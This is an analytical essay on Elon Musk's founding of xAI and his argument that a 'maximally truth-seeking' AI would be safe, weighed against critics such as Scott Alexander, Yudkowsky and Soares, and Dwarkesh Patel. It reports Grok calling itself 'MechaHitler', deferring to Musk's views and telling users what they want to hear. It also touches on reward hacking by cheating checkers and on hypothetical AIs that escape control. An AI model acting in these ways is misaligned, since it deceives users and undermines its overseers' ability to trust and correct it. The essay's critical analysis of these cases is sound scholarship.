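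The terms of the pause also suited a newcomer. It covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, which the Institute said very few companies could build. xAI had no model yet, so it could have spent all six months hiring people, buying chips and training its first systems while OpenAI paused.

The Institute had argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. xAI's record supports this, since the company took almost eight months from incorporation to unveil its first chatbot, and a pause starting in late March would have ended by then. But a company that is behind still gains something from every month the leader loses, even if it doesn't catch up. Tegmark found the whole theory "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that the letter was not about one company, which is good evidence about the Institute's motives but not about Musk's.

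Savitt asked Musk at the trial why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatures, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. (That report says he signed shortly before xAI was incorporated, but the Nevada filing predates the letter.) The answer is weak because a non-binding letter works only by persuading people, and that depends partly on who is asking.

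Musk has a better explanation for building a rival. In the April interview he said that Google and OpenAI had become the main players and that the world needed a third option. When he launched xAI in July, he said he would pause developing superintelligence if he could, but did not think this was realistic. Altman had reasoned similarly when he proposed OpenAI in May 2015. The reasoning is coherent, but anyone could use it to justify starting another laboratory, and each new laboratory speeds up the race that the Institute wanted to slow.

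The dates show that Musk had taken the first step towards an AI company before he asked others to pause, and that he kept quiet about it. They don't show what he wanted most. Someone can sincerely support a pause while expecting it to fail and preparing for that, and Musk's worries about AI are much older than xAI. Whether he held xAI back during a general pause, once it was ready to train something beyond GPT-4, would have been more revealing, but no such pause happened. He probably meant the warning, and he must also have known that heeding it would require almost no sacrifice from him.

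His latest stated position is the same, but it could now put him at a disadvantage. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Altman agreed, and Musk posted "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reported that all three men called for stronger safeguards and government-backed oversight, though Musk's three-word post mentions neither. Musk did not say what xAI would do differently.

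### The founding team

Musk launched xAI with eleven co-founders, most of them from Google. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, came from DeepMind, as did Manuel Kroiss, Toby Pohlen and Guodong Zhang. Zihang Dai, Christian Szegedy and Yuhuai Wu had worked elsewhere at Google. Kyle Kosic came from OpenAI, Greg Yang from Microsoft, Ross Nordeen from Tesla and Jimmy Ba from the University of Toronto. Musk had tried to hire researchers away from Google in 2015 to counter it, and in 2023 he was doing so again, this time to counter OpenAI as well.

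Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, advised the new company. In March he had defended the pause letter, telling Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. His involvement suggests that safety was at least part of the plan.

### Legal form

xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, within about three months of Musk's first lawsuit over OpenAI's pursuit of profit. OpenAI went the other way. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, in which the original nonprofit received 26 percent and Microsoft 27 percent. Of the two companies, OpenAI is therefore the one with a public purpose in its charter. This matters less than it may seem, since that form puts no limit on profits.

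Under questioning, Musk agreed that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X were all for-profit and called them all "socially beneficial". Savitt asked why he had not started a nonprofit since leaving OpenAI. Musk replied that he thought he already had by founding OpenAI, "but they stole it", Ortutay reported. The Mendocino Voice also quotes him asking, "Why would I create another one?"

This is a fair defence against one form of the hypocrisy charge. Musk's legal case was that OpenAI had taken charitable gifts and then turned itself into a business, and xAI never asked for charitable gifts. But he made a broader claim when asked about OpenAI's safety protocols, saying that a company seeking profit could not be safe, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). When Savitt asked whether the profit motive was a problem for xAI too, Musk conceded that it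 was an issue across the board, The Verge reported. If so, he added to the problem by founding xAI. Judge Gonzalez Rogers made a similar point when Musk's lawyer complained that it was ironic for OpenAI to keep talk of extinction from the jury: "It is also ironic that your client is developing the same technology."

In February 2025, Musk and an investor group that included xAI offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and Altman turned them down. Musk's lawyers then said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI's board halted its conversion to a for-profit, according to *Elon Musk says he’ll withdraw his $97 billion bid* (Botros, 2025).

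### Openness

xAI has published some of its models, but late. On 17 March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI, it released the weights of Grok-1. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run or modify the model. It released those of Grok-2 in August 2025, when Grok-4 was already out. Savitt asked in April 2026 whether xAI had opened its advanced versions of Grok, and Musk said: "No, but it will."

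Publishing old models helps researchers and gives away little to competitors. But Musk demanded much more of OpenAI in his *Complaint*. He wanted it to be open about its leading model, a standard xAI also fails to meet. He could appeal to the safety exception he allowed in the same document, but in court he said only that openness would come later.

### Control

In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wanted an ironclad agreement that no single person would control AGI. xAI has not announced one, and Musk has moved the company among his other businesses with little visible resistance. In December 2023, he had Nvidia send 12,000 AI chips meant for Tesla to X, his social network. Tesla was to receive chips from X's later orders instead. Musk's departure from OpenAI was supposed to prevent this sort of conflict of interest.

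In March 2025 xAI bought X with shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after its debts. In February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined company, valuing it at $250 billion. Musk was on both sides of each deal. SpaceX renamed the business SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. The business has had outside shareholders since SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026, but they own shares in a rocket company with AI as one division, and Musk runs SpaceX.

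All eleven of Musk's co-founders at xAI have left. About half had gone by February 2026. Zhang and Dai followed in early March, during an audit by SpaceX and Tesla, and Nordeen, the last, left later that month. The departures alone prove little about how Musk runs a company, since AI researchers change jobs often and OpenAI has lost most of its founders too. But no co-founder remains at xAI to object to his decisions, as Brockman and Sutskever did at OpenAI in 2017.

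### Distillation

On 30 April 2026 Savitt asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. A developer distils a model by sending it many questions and training another model on its answers. The new model picks up much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called the exchange perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far.

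Musk first replied that AI companies generally do this to one another. When asked whether that meant yes, he said "Partly", and added that it was standard to use other companies' models to validate one's own. Validation, or checking one model's answers against another's, is a much milder practice than training on the other model's answers. His answer does not show how much of Grok came from OpenAI's models or which versions were affected.

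In August 2026, the month SpaceX completed its purchase of the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models, citing contract violations by Musk's companies. It lifted the restriction on 2 December.

Distillation is awkward for xAI, even if everyone does it. Musk had accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT to lie and presented xAI as a third option, but xAI then trained Grok partly on the output of OpenAI's models. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its skills but also its biases and mistakes, unless the developer filters them out.

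## The TruthGPT argument and what xAI built

Musk introduced the name on 17 February 2023, when he posted "What we need is TruthGPT" (Fortune, 2023). He explained the idea to Tucker Carlson in an interview that Fox News recorded on 13 April and aired on 17 April. He said he would build "a maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe" (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*). He thought this might be the best path to safety, because an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, who are "an interesting part of the universe".

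He also complained to Carlson that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. He called this "simply another way of being untruthful" and a "path to AI dystopia", according to The Epoch Times' *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks ‘Digital God’*.

The name TruthGPT covers two separate claims. The complaint is about what a chatbot tells its users today, while the safety claim is about what a far more capable AI would do to people if nobody could stop it. An evasive, preachy chatbot could be harmless, and making it scrupulously fair about politics would not rule out a successor that kills everyone.

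### Political correctness and HAL 9000

ABC News reported that ChatGPT's designers had programmed safeguards to keep it from taking up controversial opinions or expressing hate speech. A chatbot that declines to take sides on abortion isn't lying, and neither is one that has picked up a left-wing slant from its training data, though it may be wrong. Musk's charge of lying fits only where a developer trains a model to deny what it would otherwise state as true. He defined political correctness in roughly this way in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it meant an AI saying things "that it doesn't believe".

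Musk connects this complaint to safety through the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. At xAI's launch discussion in July 2023, someone asked whether TruthGPT had been his main motive for starting the company. According to a transcript on Readwise, he answered with the story of HAL 9000, a spaceship's computer with orders to take the crew to an alien monolith and also to keep them from knowing about it. HAL therefore decides to deliver them dead, and Musk draws the lesson that nobody should force an AI to lie.

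This argument is partly sensible. People can supervise an AI much more easily if it reports honestly on what it is doing, and training it to hide some things might teach it to hide others. But HAL kills the crew because it puts its orders above their lives, and an honest computer with the same priorities could kill them too. HAL could also have told the astronauts that it was not free to discuss the mission, which is much closer to what ChatGPT does when it declines a question.

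Patel pointed out that developers use little of their training compute on politics. They use more on problems with an automatic checker, where a model can earn its reward by cheating the checker and claiming success. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", since a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel replied that an AI could be right about the physics and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk accepted that we want more from an AI than knowledge of what is physically real, though he still thought that knowledge "a very big deal". Musk's warning about teaching AI to lie is therefore sound, but removing political correctness would address only a small part of the problem.

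### The safety argument

Musk has never set out the safety claim formally, and he hedges it with words like "might" and "unlikely". It seems to need four premises:

1. A developer can train an AI whose main goal is to understand the universe.
2. Training the AI to be truthful is a way of giving it that goal.
3. An AI with that goal will find humans interesting, and will not destroy what interests it.
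4. The AI could not replace humans with anything that would interest it more.

Therefore, such an AI is unlikely to annihilate humans.

### Can training produce the goal?

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote one of the first detailed replies, Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), published days after the launch discussion. A correspondent had sent Musk Alexander's earlier essay "Should AI Be Open?" in January 2016. In his reply, Alexander said he felt "deep affection" for the plan and agreed that there was something creepy about programming one culture's morality into an AI. But he thought xAI could not carry out the plan, and that the result would be bad if it did.

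Developers train a modern AI by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, not by writing a goal into it, and many different goals would lead to the same rewarded behaviour. Suppose xAI rewards an AI whenever it acts curious. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. It may have learned the goal Musk intended, or it may have learned to seek certainty about every atom in the solar system. In the second case, it might destroy the solar system once it was powerful enough, because it could then be sure that it knew everything there. If it had learned to seek complexity, it might prefer random noise to people, since noise is more complex by some mathematical definitions.

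Alexander accepted that every AI company has this problem, but he thought Musk's choice of goal made it worse. Companies can practise on obedient chatbots, because customers want obedience. A maximally curious AI has a less obvious use in office work, so its developers would get less practice before the stakes became high. An owner could also order an obedient AI to be curious and then to stop if it started vivisecting people, whereas an AI with curiosity as its basic goal might not stop when told.

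Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same objection more bluntly in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that training an AI to seek truth is not a method for making it robustly care about truth.

When Patel raised the problem, Musk said that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. Trying is better than having no plan, but Alexander's alternative was an AI that follows orders. Musk also said xAI was working on "debuggers" that would let engineers trace a mistake, or an attempt to deceive, back to the stage of training that caused it. This is a better answer, because such tools might reveal which goal an AI had actually learned. But they would be just as useful for an AI with any other goal, and Musk credited Anthropic with good work on them.

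### Knowing and wanting

The second premise conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the idea that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. What an agent believes about the world is distinct from how it wants the world to be, so a doctor and a poisoner may have the same knowledge of toxicology but use it for different ends.

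Under the thesis, a very intelligent system could have understanding the universe as its goal, as Musk wants, but a developer could not give it that goal just by making its beliefs accurate. An AI that wanted only money or territory would also need accurate beliefs about physics. Musk's test of whether the rocket flies therefore cannot distinguish an AI that values truth from one that only uses it to pursue other goals.

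In July 2023 Musk said he would not call anything AGI until it had solved a fundamental question, and asked, "Where's that Riemann hypothesis solution?" The Riemann hypothesis is a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians could check every line of an AI's proof and still not know what the AI would do if it had power over people.

Patel gave the example of physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. They discovered new physics, he argued, so they must have sought the truth in at least that respect, but nobody would have wanted them to become more and more powerful. Musk replied that people stuck in a system do not necessarily believe in it. He cited Wernher von Braun, whom he said the Nazis put on death row for wanting to go to the moon rather than make weapons. "But then he helped them, right?" Patel asked. Musk said that people who cannot escape a system will do their physics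 within it. This may excuse some of the physicists, but it concedes Patel's point, since they did accurate physics and still built weapons for Hitler.

Better reasoning can sometimes improve values. Alexander pointed out that people who accepted slavery also believed in kindness and freedom, and that some of them eventually noticed the contradiction. But these people started with mostly good principles, and he thought an AI would need to start with some too. Musk wanted to avoid giving an AI moral principles because a developer would have to decide whose morality to use.

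Musk also preferred truth to morality as a goal for AI because he worried that an AI trained to be good could flip into its opposite. AI researchers call this the Waluigi effect, after the evil double of Nintendo's Luigi. Musk argued that physics cannot flip because there is no "not physics". Alexander saw little evidence for the effect, noting that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard to reject Nazism and this had never made it praise Hitler. He added that if goals can flip, a curious AI might come to prefer boring moon dust to interesting cities. Musk is right that facts have no opposite, but this objection concerns the desire to learn them, which does have one.

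### Interesting to whom, and for what?

Alexander wrote that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI, he argued, might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might keep people in tanks, or dissect a few thousand and simulate the rest. Even if it wanted to see humans flourish, it might eventually learn what it wanted to know and move on.

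Musk offered a comparison, telling Carlson that humans could wipe out chimpanzees but choose not to (Bateman, 2023). In 2026, Patel objected that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not expanding the range of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people have made protected zones for them. Patel asked whether this was the best case for humans. Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilization, and that he would tell it, "Hey, Grok, that's your daddy."

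The comparison shows that a more intelligent species can leave a less intelligent one alive. But chimpanzees are endangered, those in reserves have no say in the boundaries, and people experimented on chimpanzees for decades out of scientific interest. The reserves exist at least partly because some people care about chimpanzees for their own sake, which is a moral attitude and not a form of curiosity.

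An AI could keep humans alive for study without giving them any freedom or caring about their welfare. This objection does not contradict Musk's original claim in April 2023, which was only that the AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans, but it is a serious problem for his later statement that a curious AI would be "pro-humanity".

### More interesting than rocks

Musk usually defends the last premise by comparing Earth with Mars. He says that he loves Mars but it is mostly rocks, and that a future with humanity is more interesting than one without. Patel replied that the relevant comparison was with whatever the AI could turn us into. Alexander had earlier asked what would happen if intelligent lizard-people were more interesting than humans.

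Musk made his best argument in his answer to Patel, saying that destroying humanity would free up only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots or solar cells, while the AI would lose all the information about how humans might develop. Many copies of the same robot would not be worth that loss. An AI with a galaxy to work with would give up almost nothing by keeping one inhabited planet.

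This is a good reason not to swap humans for identical robots. But Patel pointed out that an AI could make a million different kinds of robot. These would also provide new information, and the AI could design them to be as interesting as possible. It might also scan people and then keep only the information, as Alexander predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares object that happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths. Keeping humanity would take few resources, which partly answers them, but an AI that cared only about truth would still have no reason to use even those resources on humans if it could learn more by other means.

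### From truth to curiosity to consciousness

Musk has kept the slogan but changed what he promises. In April 2023 he told Carlson that the big questions about AI were whether humanity would control its destiny and future. By July, in the launch discussion, he was describing the AI as "maximally curious" as well as truth-seeking. Dezeen reported that he knew of no better idea for making AI safe.

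He sounded more resigned in July 2025, around the launch of Grok 4. According to Fortune (2025), he said that even if AI proved bad for humanity, he would want to be there to see it.

By February 2026 he had given up on keeping AI under human control, and told Patel that it would be foolish to assume people could control machines with a million times more intelligence than all of humanity. He also had a new argument for xAI's mission. He reasoned that an AI must exist in order to understand the universe, and that understanding takes intelligence and probably consciousness, so the AI will want to spread both. He called humanity's survival a "corollary", because a curious AI would want to know where humanity will go.

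Each step makes the conclusion weaker for humans. An AI that wants more intelligence and consciousness in the universe can get them from other AIs, and Musk expects AI to supply more than 99 percent of all intelligence eventually. He told Patel that he was "very pro-human" and wanted to make sure humans were "along for the ride". But he also said he was not sure AI was the main risk he worried about, and that it would be good if intelligence carried on into the future, ideally including human intelligence. By his own account, he helped found OpenAI because Larry Page thought it would be fine for AI to wipe out humans so long as AI survived. Musk still differs from Page in wanting humans to survive, but he is much closer to Page's position than he was in 2015.

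### Grok's instructions

xAI never released a product called TruthGPT, but Musk describes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". The company steers it through training and through a system prompt, a set of instructions placed ahead of each user's message. One version for Grok 4, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces, allowed it to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

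Other instructions fitted that aim less well. In February 2025, users noticed that xAI had changed the prompt to keep Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as sources of misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee for the change. He said xAI reverted it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point".

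In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*. The article noted that Musk had also spread the unfounded claim that South Africa's leaders were encouraging such a genocide. Grok also told a user that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI blamed a "programming error", which an NDTV opinion writer found hard to believe.

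The July episode was worse. xAI had instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic comments, invoked Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed posts. Musk said this happened because Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". He also complained that changing the prompt had not solved the problem, which he thought lay in the underlying model.

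In the same month, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI eventually instructed it not to consult what Musk, the company or earlier versions of Grok had said. Deferring to an owner's opinions is a poor way to seek the truth, though xAI had apparently not intended Grok to do this.

xAI's explanations imply that one employee or one error could make a supposedly truth-seeking AI cast doubt on the Holocaust. If those explanations are false, xAI was not truthful about its own product. But Grok sometimes contradicts Musk. When it cited Media Matters, a liberal watchdog he has sued, he wrote, "Shame on you, Grok", and called the chatbot's sourcing terrible.

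### Measuring Grok

The largest study of Grok's accuracy is fairly encouraging. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected 1,671,841 fact-check requests that X users made to the Grok and Perplexity bots between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0 percent of the time. The versions of Grok available to developers through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did, at a rate not significantly below that 64 percent. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers do, so Grok's ratings did not simply favor Musk's political allies.

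*PoliticsBench* (2026) supports part of Musk's complaint about the political slant of other companies' models. It put eight models through 20 role-played scenarios and scored them from -100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, clearly left of centre. Grok averaged -7.81, which was not significantly different from neutral. But its scores varied nearly four times as much as most of the others', and with only 20 scenarios its true average could plausibly lie between about -22 and +7. A model whose scores vary widely in both directions can average close to neutral and still slant left or right in each conversation.

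*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether six AI systems change their answers to suit the user. In 7,500 conversations, scripted users revealed a randomly assigned view on a topic, asked the system for its own position and then pressed it twice. Two AI models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored the answers from 0 to 10.

On a climate change scale where 10 matched the scientific consensus, Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 in its first answers to users who had revealed nothing about themselves. It averaged 8.35 with users who strongly accepted the evidence and 6.78 with strong sceptics. For four of the other five systems, the gap between those two groups was less than 0.2. In between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics, Grok agreed with them outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. This is closer to what Musk accused OpenAI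 of than a constant left-wing slant would be, because Grok states the scientific consensus to users it knows nothing about but weakens it for those who reject it.

Grok did better on other topics. It condemned Nazism in every conversation, including those with users sympathetic to it, and scored a perfect 10. On abortion, it declined to give its own view in 85 percent of answers. That is close to what Musk recommended for subjective questions in July 2023, which was to explain what follows from each set of beliefs. ChatGPT took a position on abortion over 90 percent of the time and leaned liberal by default.

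When Grok did take a position on abortion, its answer depended on the user's politics and the version of Grok. In February 2026, on a scale where 10 meant legal in all cases, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 gave strong liberals answers between 3.9 and 4.7 and strong conservatives an average of 0.83. Its answers no longer matched liberal users' views but still matched those of conservatives. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI had intended the change.

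Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written by its model, has a similar slant. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives the example of Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who in 2019 signed a law restricting abortion. Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally, while Grokipedia begins its sentence by calling him a "longstanding pro-life advocate". This single example is weak evidence, but the paper also cites early studies that found Grokipedia's framing was further to the right than Wikipedia's and its coverage of politicians less neutral.

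Musk was largely right that most chatbots lean left, although a chatbot can lean left without lying. The evidence does not support his suggestion that xAI would build one that simply told the truth. Grok is reasonably accurate, but it has a different political slant and tends to tell some users what they want to hear.

None of this is strong evidence about whether a truth-seeking superintelligence would spare humanity. Grok has no power to destroy or preserve humanity, and a chatbot trained to answer questions doesn't test how an AI whose main goal is to understand the universe would behave. Even perfect accuracy would not show what goals such an AI would have.

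Grok's record is weak evidence about whether developers can give an AI the goal they intend. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Musk's plan failed in the MechaHitler episode because nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI, as they had predicted. They probably read too much into it, because xAI had changed an instruction rather than training Grok to have a new goal, and an AI can misread an instruction whatever its goals are. But Grok praised Hitler after xAI had asked it for well-substantiated claims, and an instruction in plain English should be much easier to get right than a lasting love of truth.
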